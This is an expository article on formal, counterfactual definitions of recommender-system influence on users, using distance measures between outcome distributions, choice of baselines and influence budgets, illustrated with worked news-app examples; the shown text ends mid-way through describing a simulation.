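# Formal definitions of influence by recommender systems on user beliefs and behaviour

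## Recommender systems and what they can change in a user

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a particular person will see from a large collection. They rank posts on social media and stories in news apps, pick the next song on a streaming service, and select the products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as an example of where this matters, because nobody can search for an event they do not yet know has happened.

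What people see can affect what they do, believe and want. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have tried to define exactly what it means for a recommender system to influence someone. The formal definitions compare how people turn out under one system with how they would have turned out under another. That comparison requires knowing what the system does and what could change in the person.

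### From a stock of stories to the next slate

Suppose that every morning Ruth opens a news app that holds several thousand stories. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents to describe how platforms usually choose what to show. Moderation filters remove stories that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then picks the candidates that Ruth might plausibly want, about 500 on a large platform. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the top of the list so that she does not get several versions of the same story. The list she sees is called the slate.

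On most platforms the score is mainly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, meaning observable user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and lingering on an item. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified formula in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with further terms for time spent and penalties for signs of clickbait or poor-quality news. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that Ruth will like a story about the town budget, a 2% chance that she will comment on it and a 1% chance that she will share it. Those three terms add up to 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.26. A story about a storm, with chances of 5%, 5% and 3%, gets 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50. If the remaining terms are equal, the storm story ranks above the budget story, even though Ruth is only half as likely to like it.

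Ruth opens the storm story, reads half of it and leaves. The app logs the slate, the click and the reading time. Her next slate may already differ, because her history is part of what the system works from. Every so often engineers also retrain the prediction models on the logs of all readers, and then the rule itself changes, so that the same history would now produce a different slate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write the rule, or recommender policy, as π:

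s_{t+1} ~ π(s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})

Here s_{0:t} stands for all the slates up to time t, x_{0:t} for the choices the user made from them, and ~ means the policy may pick the next slate partly by chance. In this notation, the whole pipeline, from moderation to reordering, is one policy.

The log has a large gap because it contains no reactions to stories left off the slate. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), who train music recommenders on such logs in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, give this as the reason engineers cannot measure how well a new policy performs just by replaying it on old data.

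### The next click and the longer run

The simplest target for a policy is the user's next response. The app ranks first whatever Ruth is most likely to click now, and the score doesn't include what she does tomorrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling* (2018) illustrates what this leaves out with two stories that earn the same immediate reward, one about a thunderstorm and one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. A reader has probably had enough of thunderstorms after the first story, but may well go on to read more about basketball after the second.

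A long-horizon policy aims at the total over many steps. The usual total is the discounted return,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now (say, 1 for a click), r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Matveev and colleagues set γ at 0.9. With that value, a thunderstorm story that earns one click and no more has a return of 1, while a basketball story that leads to two further clicks has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A next-click policy has no reason to choose between them; a long-horizon policy chooses basketball.

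Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding policies with a high return. Matveev and colleagues use a version that raises the probability of each recommendation according to the reward that followed it in the rest of the session. Their policy beat ordinary next-item prediction on estimated session reward, but the estimates came from logged data and a model of listeners' feedback, not from a test with live listeners. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a news recommender whose reward combined clicks with a measure of how actively readers came back. Its developers tried it in a commercial app.

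Whether a recommender uses reinforcement learning does not reliably indicate how far ahead it optimises, however. Matveev and colleagues note that two deployed recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use the method to align their output with an existing ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has lengthened the horizon without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes adding to Pinterest's rankers predictions of what a user would do later in the session, such as saving or downloading images. On the Related Pins page, this raised the number of sessions with some meaningful action by 0.15% compared with rankers that predicted only immediate engagement. The effect on one person is small, but Pinterest thought the change worth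 deploying.

One of Pinterest's rewards relates directly to what a user might come to want. The engineers doubled the training weight of examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike their established interests, and the share of weekly users active in two or more areas of use then rose by 0.18%. Click data are consistent both with these users acquiring new interests and with their already having interests that the old ranker never served.

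When a recommender policy has a long horizon, what a user will be like next month affects today's ranking, so researchers who study the incentive to influence users focus especially on such policies. But a policy that optimizes only for the next click also changes its users. Carroll and colleagues argue that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences, whatever its designers intend.

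### Exposure, behaviour, belief and preference

Exposure is what the slate shows Ruth, and behaviour is what she observably does. A belief is something she takes to be true, more or less firmly, about the world or the stories on offer. A preference is her inner ranking of the options. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs from preferences by their function: beliefs inform a person of what the world is like, and preferences of what it ought to be like.

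A recommender can change what a user is shown without changing what the user does. Suppose the app replaces a film review with a story about a rail strike. Ruth scrolls past the story, as she would have scrolled past the review, and opens the football report she would have opened anyway. Even when a user clicks on a recommended item, the recommender may not have caused the click. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), a study of product recommendations, concludes that they caused only about a quarter of the clicks made through them, even under assumptions that favour the recommender. In the remaining cases, the shoppers would have found the product another way.

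A platform can change a user's behaviour without changing her beliefs or tastes. Thorburn and colleagues observe that people press the "like" button more often if a platform makes it bigger. After such a change, Ruth's log shows more likes than last week, although her slate, beliefs and tastes are the same.

Her beliefs can change without the log recording it. For example, a neighbour might tell her that the football correspondent's transfer rumours usually turn out wrong. She then trusts his reports less, but she enjoys them as much as ever and keeps opening them. The app can also cause such a change through a headline. She might read that the library will close in June and believe it without opening the story.

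A user's preferences can also change without an immediate change in what they click on. Suppose Ruth comes back from a summer holiday at an archaeological dig wanting to read about archaeology more than anything else. The app has no archaeology stories, so she clicks on football as before. If an archaeology story appears in the autumn and she opens it, the log will make it look as if her preferences changed then, rather than in the summer.

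In real use the four usually change together, and separating them takes careful experimental design. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated exposure, belief and behaviour on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. They took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each of more than 1,000 users and divided them at random into three groups. For six months the site could recommend films from one group. Films from the second appeared only in surveys that asked users how good they expected a film to be, and films from the third appeared in neither place. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group, about 1.4% of those that appeared only in surveys, and about 3.0% of those open to recommendation. Bringing a film to mind therefore accounted for little of the effect. The surveys suggest that much of the rest came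 from changes in belief, because when users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction. However, a survey question is an unusual form of exposure, and a place on a list of recommendations may hold attention better for reasons unrelated to information.

The MovieLens study models how well a film suits a user as a fixed fact that the user gradually learns, so the user's beliefs can change but their tastes cannot. Franklin and colleagues would object to this as a general account, since in theirs preferences shape behaviour and behaviour also creates new preferences. For example, if an app keeps putting cycling at the top and a user keeps opening it, the user may come to like cycling.

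### What would have happened otherwise

Ruth's response to a given slate is uncertain. She might open the football report on 60 mornings out of 100, the political lead on 30 and nothing on 10. A list of the possible outcomes with the chance of each is a probability distribution. A whole readership also has a probability distribution, in which each probability can be the proportion of people who respond in a given way. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) uses "probability" in this sense.

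Distributions matter because averages can hide a change. If 100 readers all rate a proposed tax 5 out of 10, and a month later half rate it 2 and half rate it 8, every reader's rating has changed but the average is still 5.

To say that the app caused a change, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened under some other policy. Suppose the publisher can rank stories by engagement or show the newest first. Ruth will read a certain number of political stories this week if the first policy is in force, and a certain number, perhaps the same, if the second is. These are her potential outcomes. Holland writes them Y_t(u) and Y_c(u), for a person u under a treatment t and a control c, and defines the effect on that person as

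Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

If the numbers are 9 and 8, ranking by engagement causes Ruth to read one more political story than newest-first would. Compared with an app that has no politics, the same feed would have an effect of 9. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Ruth lives through this week only once, under one policy, so nobody can observe both numbers for her. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

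Comparing a user's reading before and after a change in ranking does not isolate the effect of that change, because other things that affect her reading may also change. Suppose she read 5 political stories a week in January, when the publisher showed the newest stories first, and 9 a week in March, after it had switched to engagement ranking. An election campaign began in February, and under the old policy she would have read 8 a week in March, so the switch accounts for only 1 of the 4 additional stories. If a campaign had ended in February instead, her reading might have stayed level even if the switch had increased it relative to the old policy.

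Holland sets out two assumptions that a before-and-after comparison requires. For a recommender, a user's response to the old policy must not depend on when it is measured, and exposure to the old policy must not affect her response to the new one. Both assumptions can hold for laboratory equipment, but they are hard to believe of a person who follows the news, remembers what she read earlier, and has preferences that routinely change without a recommender's influence, as Carroll and colleagues say people's preferences do.

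The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of Ruth's own. The publisher randomly assigns readers to the two policies, then subtracts the average Y_c in one group from the average Y_t in the other. The campaign reaches both groups alike, so its effect cancels out. Without random assignment, comparing different people can mislead about as easily as comparing one person at different dates. For example, Wang and colleagues report that the median time before Pinterest users returned was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, and they call this result observational. Keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, whatever the ranker does.

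### Measuring a change before judging it

Suppose a properly randomised trial finds that the engagement-ranked feed raised the share of readers who put climate policy among their main concerns from 20% to 26%. Two editors can agree on this six-point effect even if one calls it public education and the other calls it pushing an agenda. If "influence" meant bad influence, they would have to settle that disagreement before they could say whether the feed had influenced anybody.

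Some writers want a definition of influence that does not judge whether the influence is wrong. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) define influence as one agent taking an action that causes a change in another, and accept that this makes all human communication influence, including good arguments. They separately list properties that might make a given case wrong, such as secrecy, harm and the bypassing of reason. The definitions of words such as "manipulation" and "nudging" are still disputed, so a measurement that depended on one of them would be disputed too.

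Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics don't account for changes in a user's preferences. A system could completely overwrite those preferences and still appear to perform well as long as the user stayed engaged, so preference change has to be measured separately.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) shows how one formalism can include both measurement and judgement while keeping them separate. It treats preference change as natural in itself, and measures the distance between a user's expected preferences under a candidate policy and under a baseline policy. It then sets a budget B, the most cumulative influence that a system may exert. The two editors could accept the same distance and still disagree about B, but they would first need to agree on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the appropriate baseline varies with cultural and developmental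 context. If one editor compares the feed with a newest-first feed and the other compares it with the old printed front page, they may report quite different amounts of influence, and both may have measured correctly.

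## Influence as a difference between two distributions

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use a broad definition of influence, an action by one agent that causes a change in another, which gives no way to tell a large influence from a small one. If Ruth's news app changes its ranking in March, a researcher measuring its influence must also decide which possible change in Ruth to measure, when to measure it, which ranking she would otherwise have had, and how to quantify the difference.

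### The general definition

Let A and B be two recommender policies, and let Z_t be the user's state at time t. The state can be what she does, what she believes or what she prefers, as long as it is the same kind of thing on both sides of the comparison. The influence of A relative to B at time t is then

I_t(A, B) = d( P(Z_t | do(A)), P(Z_t | do(B)) )

Here P(Z_t | do(A)) is the probability distribution of the user's state under policy A, and d measures how far apart two distributions are, equalling zero when they are identical.

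Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use "do" for the distribution that results when someone sets a variable from outside, rather than the distribution among cases where the variable happens to have that value. The distinction matters if the app lets readers choose their own ranking and people who love politics mostly choose A. Readers with A will then read more politics than readers with B, even if the ranking has no effect on what anyone reads.

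The size of the influence also depends on when it is measured. A feed that puts a rail strike at the top on Monday may double the number of people who know about it that evening, but by Friday everyone may have heard about it from colleagues, and the feed's influence on that belief would then be zero. Other effects grow slowly, and a week-long test will miss them.

Carroll and colleagues work with a distribution of this kind for preferences. They write

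P( u_H^{π′} | s_{0:T}, x_{0:T} )

for the preferences u that a user would have at a future time H if a new policy π′ took over at time T, given the slates s she has seen and the choices x she has made so far. One can calculate the same thing for the old policy and compare the two. Both calculations start from the same history, so any difference between them at time H comes from the policies. The spread of such a distribution has two sources, however. Part of it is real chance in what will happen to the user, and part is the analyst's ignorance about what she prefers today.

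### What a distribution of beliefs can mean

"Distribution of beliefs" can mean one person's degrees of belief, the probability that she will end up in each possible state of mind, or the spread of views across a population. The measured influence of the same event can differ depending on which of these one compares.

Suppose there is a rumour that the town library will close. Under policy B, Ruth will end the month 60% sure that it is true. Under policy A, the app will show her either a leaked council memo or the mayor's denial, each with probability one half. She would end the month 90% sure if she saw the memo and 30% sure if she saw the denial.

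Her degrees of belief are a distribution over two possibilities, that the library closes and that it stays open. Under B this distribution is (0.6, 0.4). Under A it is (0.9, 0.1) if she sees the memo and (0.3, 0.7) if she sees the denial. In both cases, policy A moves 0.3 of her confidence from one possibility to the other relative to B.

Under B she is certain to finish at 60% confidence, and under A she has an even chance of finishing at 90% or at 30%. These two distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing only her expected confidence would show no influence, because the average of 90% and 30% is also 60%.

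A survey measures the spread of beliefs across a population. If a thousand readers were all like Ruth, and the app chose between memo and denial separately for each, about half would finish at 90% and half at 30%, so the spread across the population would match the probabilities for Ruth. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) uses one symbol for both the opinion distribution of a population and the probability distribution for a generic user. That works for a reader picked at random but not for Ruth in particular, since 60% of readers may support a tax while Ruth is certain to oppose it.

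### Four ways to measure the distance

The choice of d matters. In *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten measures and show that two distributions can approach each other quickly by one measure and slowly, or not at all, by another. To see how four common measures differ, suppose that Ruth's reading is 0.2 politics, 0.5 sport and 0.3 science under policy B, and 0.4 politics, 0.4 sport and 0.2 science under policy A.

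**Total variation** adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

Total variation is also the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. Here that event is "the story Ruth opens is about politics", which has a probability of 0.4 under A and 0.2 under B. Total variation runs from 0 to 1, but Gibbs and Su note that some authors leave out the halving, so figures from different sources may not be directly comparable. It does not depend on how similar the categories are. The result would have been the same if politics had gained its whole 0.2 from sport or from science.

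**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, also called relative entropy, depends on ratios:

KL(A‖B) = Σ P_A(x) ln( P_A(x) / P_B(x) ) = 0.4 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.667 ≈ 0.107 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms. The divergence measures how quickly someone who saw only Ruth's reading could tell which policy she had. Each story she opens under A multiplies the odds in favour of A by a geometric average of about e^0.107, or 1.11. Divergence adds up over independent observations, so thirty independent stories give about 3.2 nats and multiply the odds by about 25.

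Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence of B from A is about 0.095 nats, compared with 0.107 for A from B. It can also be infinite when the two distributions are almost the same. If archaeology stories make up one thousandth of Ruth's reading under policy A and policy B never shows them, KL(A‖B) is infinite. This happens often with real logs, since a rare category may have no clicks in one of the groups. Like total variation, the measure does not account for how similar two topics are.

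**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M, which here is (0.3, 0.45, 0.25):

JS = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M) ≈ ½ (0.0233 + 0.0263) ≈ 0.025 nats

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, uses base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1. On that scale Ruth's figure is about 0.036 bits. Some authors take the square root, which is about 0.19 here, so a "Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.19" reported without a definition may describe the same small change. The divergence also does not account for how similar the topics are.

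**Wasserstein distance** takes the similarity between categories into account. We first set a distance between each pair of categories. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose science and politics are 1 apart, and sport is 3 from either of them. Turning Ruth's reading under B into her reading under A means moving 0.1 from sport to politics and 0.1 from science to politics, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. If the whole 0.2 had come from sport, it would have been 0.6. If all categories are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation.

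For numerical outcomes, the Wasserstein distance usually takes the absolute difference between the numbers as its cost, so it has the same units as the outcome. It doesn't show how the change is divided among people. Suppose a hundred readers each spend 20 minutes a day on the app under B. One new policy raises everyone to 21 minutes, and another raises one reader to 120 and leaves the rest at 20. The Wasserstein distance from B is 1 minute for both policies, but the total variation distance is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

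| Measure | Ruth's reading, A against B | Possible range | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | How similar the categories are |
| Kullback–Leibler, A from B | 0.107 nats | 0 to infinity | How similar the categories are |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.025 nats (0.036 bits) | 0 to 0.693 nats (1 bit) | How similar the categories are |
| Wasserstein, with the costs above | 0.4 | 0 to the largest cost | Whether many people moved a little or a few moved far |

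Janzing and colleagues argue for Kullback–Leibler divergence as a general measure of causal strength. They imagine cutting the link between a cause and its effect, so that the effect responds to a random draw from the cause's usual values instead of the cause itself. They then measure how far the resulting distribution is from the original. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats this definition and connects it with work on how one artificial agent's action changes another's next action.

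If a coin toss assigns each reader to A or B, this causal strength equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.025 nats in Ruth's example. If the publisher instead gives A to 90% of readers and B to 10%, it falls to about 0.009 nats, although each policy affects its readers just as before. Janzing and colleagues accept this dependence on the proportions because they want to measure how much of the variation that actually occurs is due to the cause, and they say they do not aim to study one specific switch. Comparing two policies does concern one specific switch, from one policy to the other, so a measure with fixed weights suits it better.

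Researchers can also build a distance around something they care about. In the model used by Carroll and colleagues, both items and preferences are lists of numbers, and the value of an item x to a user with preferences u is the product uᵀx. They compare the value of the items chosen under a policy π with the value those same items would have had to the user if her preferences had developed in some other way that the designer trusts:

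D = Σ_t E[ x_tᵀ u_t^π − x_tᵀ u_t^safe ]

Suppose the two features are politics and sport, and Ruth picks a purely political story, x = (1, 0). If her preferences are (0.8, 0.2) under the app and would otherwise have been (0.5, 0.5), that step contributes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the app had also made her detest sport, so that her preferences were (0.8, −0.9), the contribution would still be 0.3, because she chose no sport. A step's contribution can also be negative and cancel an earlier positive one. The formula measures how much better the chosen items suit the changed user. This helps detect a system that makes people easier to please, but the result can be zero even when preferences have changed a lot. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace it.

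A distance between two distributions measures influence only if both distributions describe the user, each under a different recommendation policy. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) instead uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the topics and frames of recommended articles with those in the user's reading history, where a frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject. A high value means that the recommendations differ from what the user used to read, but the user may ignore all of them, so the divergence does not measure influence.

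### Two readers who swap opinions

Suppose that under policy B, Ruth would rate a proposed tax 8 out of 10 and another reader, Omar, would rate it 2. Under policy A, Ruth would rate it 2 and Omar 8. The distribution of ratings is one 8 and one 2 under either policy, so all four distances are zero, even though the choice of policy changes each reader's rating by six points.

Gibbs and Su give an equivalent definition of total variation as the smallest possible probability that two outcomes differ, over all ways of pairing outcomes from one distribution with outcomes from the other. Wasserstein distance is likewise the smallest possible average distance between paired outcomes. Applied to a population, both therefore measure the least individual change that could account for the difference between the two distributions. The true pairing, which matches each person's outcome under policy A with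 the same person's outcome under policy B, may involve far more change. A randomised trial cannot reveal that pairing, because nobody can observe the same person under both policies, so it gives only a lower bound on individual change.

Lanzetti and colleagues show in a mathematical model how a recommender could produce such a result on a large scale. Each user's opinion x at the next step is a weighted mix of the opinion she started with, her current opinion and the recommendation u:

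x_{k+1} = α x_0 + β x_k + (1 − α − β) u_k

In the simplest version, the system draws one recommendation at random for each user and repeats it forever. Her opinion then settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u, where x₀ is her original opinion, u is the recommendation and η = α/(1 − β). Suppose the original opinions and the recommendations follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, then η is one third, and the root-mean-square shift in individual opinions is 0.94. The population distribution shifts by only 0.25 in 2-Wasserstein distance. If α = 0, each user ends up with the opinion she was shown. The root-mean-square individual shift is then 1.41, but the population distribution is the same as it was at the start.

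These figures compare opinions before and after. In this model, that comparison isolates the recommender's effect, though it would not in general, because only recommendations can change anyone's opinion. A user who only ever received her own opinion back would never change. Simulations with a recommender that occasionally tries new recommendations gave a similar pattern. When the pull of people's original opinions was weak, the settings with the largest individual changes tended to have the smallest change in the population. The pattern faded as that pull grew stronger. The model has no conversation between users and gives everyone the same α and β, so it shows that a stable opinion poll can coexist with large individual effects, but not how often this happens.

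Data collected about people before the trial can reveal some of the effects that a population average misses. Janzing and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which an outcome Y is 1 when exactly one of two independent variables, X and Z, is 1. If Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, changing X doesn't change the distribution of Y, but for any fixed value of Z it reverses Y. Let Z be the side of the tax debate that a reader was on in January, and let X be the policy. A publisher that surveyed readers in January could compare A and B separately among supporters and opponents, and would find that A reversed each group's position. The comparison would still miss swaps between two people in the same group.

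One can also define influence for each person first and average afterwards. For all four measures, the average of the individual distances is at least as large as the distance between the population distributions:

(1/n) Σ_i d(P_i^A, P_i^B) ≥ d(P̄^A, P̄^B)

where P̄ is the average of the n individual distributions. For Ruth and Omar, with total variation, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Neither figure is wrong. A referendum on the tax would come out the same under both policies, which is what someone worried about elections may want to know, while someone concerned with how far an app changes the people who use it needs the figure on the left.

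### The same average with a wider spread

The earlier tax ratings can serve as the outcomes under two policies. Under B, all hundred readers are at 5, while under A, half are at 2 and half are at 8. The average is 5 under both policies, but the total variation distance is 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, and the Wasserstein distance is 3 points. The definition captures this difference as long as one compares the full distributions and not just their averages.

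Many studies report only the difference between two averages, known as the average causal effect. Janzing and colleagues object to using it as a measure of causal strength because it reflects only changes in the mean, not other changes in the distribution.

### A change that does not happen

A recommender may also keep a person from changing. Suppose Ruth's interest in climate news is 0.7 in January, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a newest-first feed, it would fall to 0.4 by June as a new job takes up her attention. With the engagement-ranked feed, she keeps seeing striking climate stories, and her interest is still 0.7 in June.

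Ruth did not change between January and June, but the distance between the two policies in June is 0.3, so the engagement-ranked feed has influenced her. Whether this fits the wording "causes a change in another" depends on whether "change" means a difference from what she was before or from what she would have been under the other policy. The exact definition uses only the second meaning.

Carroll and colleagues consider a measure that compares against the user's initial preferences, and call it very crude. In Ruth's case, it would reverse the result by giving a score of zero to the feed that held her interest in place and a warning to the feed that let it fade. Comparing policies at the same date avoids this reversal.

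### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* uses a distance between policies as part of a rule. Its example is a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, high-stimulation items, and so may reduce people's engagement with anything longer. The divergence at time t between the candidate policy π and the baseline policy π₀ is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

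Here θ_t is the person's preference state, and E stands for its expected value under each policy. Adding up the divergences from the first step to the last gives the cumulative influence, J = Σ Δ(t). A policy is admissible only if

J ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

where B is now a number, the influence budget, and δ_max is a limit for each step.

Suppose θ_t is Ruth's taste for long articles, which would stay at 0.6 under the baseline for four weeks. One feed holds it at 0.5 throughout, so the divergence is 0.1 every week. Another feed pushes it down to 0.2 in the first week, after which it recovers fully, so the weekly divergences are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Both feeds have a cumulative influence of 0.4, which is within a budget of 0.5. A limit of 0.3 per step rules out only the second feed.

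The budget has no meaning without a stated period and step length. The small, steady shift of 0.1 adds up to 5.2 over a year of weekly measurements, and to 2.8 over the same four weeks of daily measurements. Even a tiny effect will eventually exceed any budget if it never fades.

*Constructive Alignment* presents the per-step limit as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance from the baseline at each date and does not compare one date with the next. Under a limit of 0.3, Ruth's taste for long articles could jump from 0.85 one week to 0.35 the next, because both values are 0.25 away from the baseline of 0.6. If her taste instead drifted away from the baseline by 0.02 a week, it would break the same limit in the sixteenth week. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap the change in the difference between π and π₀ from one step to the next, which is 0.5 for the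 jump and 0.02 a week for the drift.

Comparing expected values again misses a wider spread. If the preference state is a reader's rating of the tax, the policy that divides readers between 2 and 8 has the same expected state as the one that leaves them all at 5, so Δ is zero and none of the budget is used. Representing each preference state as a probability distribution does not solve this by itself. Suppose a policy gives Ruth an even chance of becoming someone who reads only politics, (1, 0), or someone who reads only sport, (0, 1), while the baseline leaves her reading both equally, (0.5, 0.5). The expected state is (0.5, 0.5) under both policies. Comparing the whole distribution of θ_t under each policy, as in the general definition, would detect the difference.

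*Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of d open. It suggests ordinary geometric distance when preferences are lists of numbers, and Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein distance when they are probability distributions. When preferences are unobservable, it suggests comparing the actions they lead to in a fixed decision context, such as the choices people make from the same slate.

Choosing a distance between distributions takes some judgement. For example, setting the distance from sport to politics at three times the distance from science to politics determines which changes count as large. Once these distances and the baseline are fixed, Δ is a measurement, whereas B and δ_max are norms that state how much change is permissible and cannot be derived from measurement. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* likewise treats its own divergences as measurements,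 and whether a high or a low value is desirable depends on the recommender's goals.

A limit on distance also treats all directions alike. A feed that draws a man into online gambling may move his preferences as far from the baseline as one that leads him away from it, in which case the limit would permit both or forbid both. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient in cases such as addiction, where preserving a person's agency may require the system to intervene.

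## The baseline against which influence is measured

The general definition compares one recommender policy with another but does not specify which other policy to use. Suppose Ruth opens 20 stories in her news app in the second week of November, and 6 of them are about crime under the app's current ranking. The table lists six baselines and how many of the 20 stories she opens would be about crime under each.

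| Baseline | Crime stories out of 20 | Difference made by the current ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth herself in May | 4 | +2 |
| A random slate | 2 | +4 |
| Newest first, from sources she follows | 8 | −2 |
| The app's previous ranking | 6 | 0 |
| The current ranking without her personal data | 5 | +1 |
| No app | 6 | 0 |

The current ranking is the same in every row. If we divide stories only into crime and everything else, its influence, measured by total variation, is 0.2 relative to the random slate and 0 relative to the previous ranking. Compared with the newest-first feed, it makes her read less about crime.

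### Ruth's own past and a random slate

Comparing Ruth with herself in May shows how much her reading has changed, but not what changed it. Bots avoid part of this problem because their interests stay as the researchers set them. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes bots that watched TikTok's main feed. The researchers compared the rate of videos matching a bot's interests with the rate in its first stretch of viewing and with a rate averaged across bots. The rate of matching videos soon rose well above both. But TikTok's algorithm also chose the videos in the first stretch, so the comparison measures how far the feed adapts to a viewer, not how it differs from a feed without that algorithm.

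A user's history is a poor standard for judging an algorithm. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often content warnings appear on recommended works and on works in users' histories. In a film catalogue with few warnings, a random recommender suggested works with warnings less often than users had chosen them. In a fan-fiction archive with more warnings, it "amplified" them more than any other method tested. The random recommender used no information about users, so the difference came from the catalogues.

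Comparing a recommender with a random slate measures the effect of having anyone select the items at all. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (2021) uses this baseline and describes random suggestions as "completely unbiased". They are unbiased in the sense that every item in the pool has the same chance of being suggested, but someone still has to choose the pool.

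*Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) describes an example with ten users and ten producers. An early stage of the recommender picks four candidates for each user, who looks only at the first item shown. Ranking the candidates by relevance gives every producer one view. Producer J is a candidate for all ten users but the most relevant for only one. If the order is random, J has a one-in-four chance of being shown first to each user and gets 2.5 views on average, while six other producers get 0.75 each. Something similar can happen on real platforms when popular items fill short candidate lists. In Ruth's case, a random draw from the 500 candidates picked for her would leave out the influence of the step that picked them. A random draw from the whole stock would include that influence, but would compare the app with a product that hardly anyone would use.

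### The chronological feed

The most commonly proposed baseline is a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Comparing against it shows what ranking adds to a user's own choice of sources. Data for this comparison sometimes exist. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) recounts that when Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one. Researchers could then compute an amplification ratio, which is the reach of a set of tweets in the algorithmic group divided by their reach in the chronological group, adjusted for group size. If 30% of the algorithmic group and 20% of the chronological group see a senator's tweets, the ratio is 1.5.

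A chronological feed ranks posts by newest first, which favours accounts that post often, although the Knight First Amendment Institute called it "nonalgorithmic" in a call for papers reprinted in *Exploring Algorithmic Amplification*. The simulated chronological feed in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) divides a user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much they post. If Ruth follows a crime desk that posts 30 stories a day and a science magazine that posts 2, the crime desk gets 15 times as much of her attention, whichever she prefers. A newest-first feed could therefore lead her to open 8 crime stories when the engagement ranking leads her to open 6.

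There is also more than one way to build a simple feed. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares a reverse-chronological baseline with one based only on who follows whom. The two spread visibility similarly across creators but differ clearly in how they spread it across individual posts. Stray and colleagues point out that a chronological feed on Facebook would require a decision about whether to include posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless.

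A less visible problem is that the platform has helped to determine whom people follow. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation in the Knight Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). In each round, 100 accounts each post a number drawn from the same normal distribution, and the closer two numbers are, the more relevant each post is to the other account. The algorithm gives some accounts an undeserved boost. For user i, it sorts the accounts j by

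d_ij − b·I_j

from smallest to largest, where d_ij is the distance between the two numbers, I_j is 1 for a favoured account and 0 for any other, and b is the size of the boost. Users follow each account they see with probability 0.05. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' impressions under the algorithm by their impressions under a chronological feed. An impression is one viewing of a post by one user.

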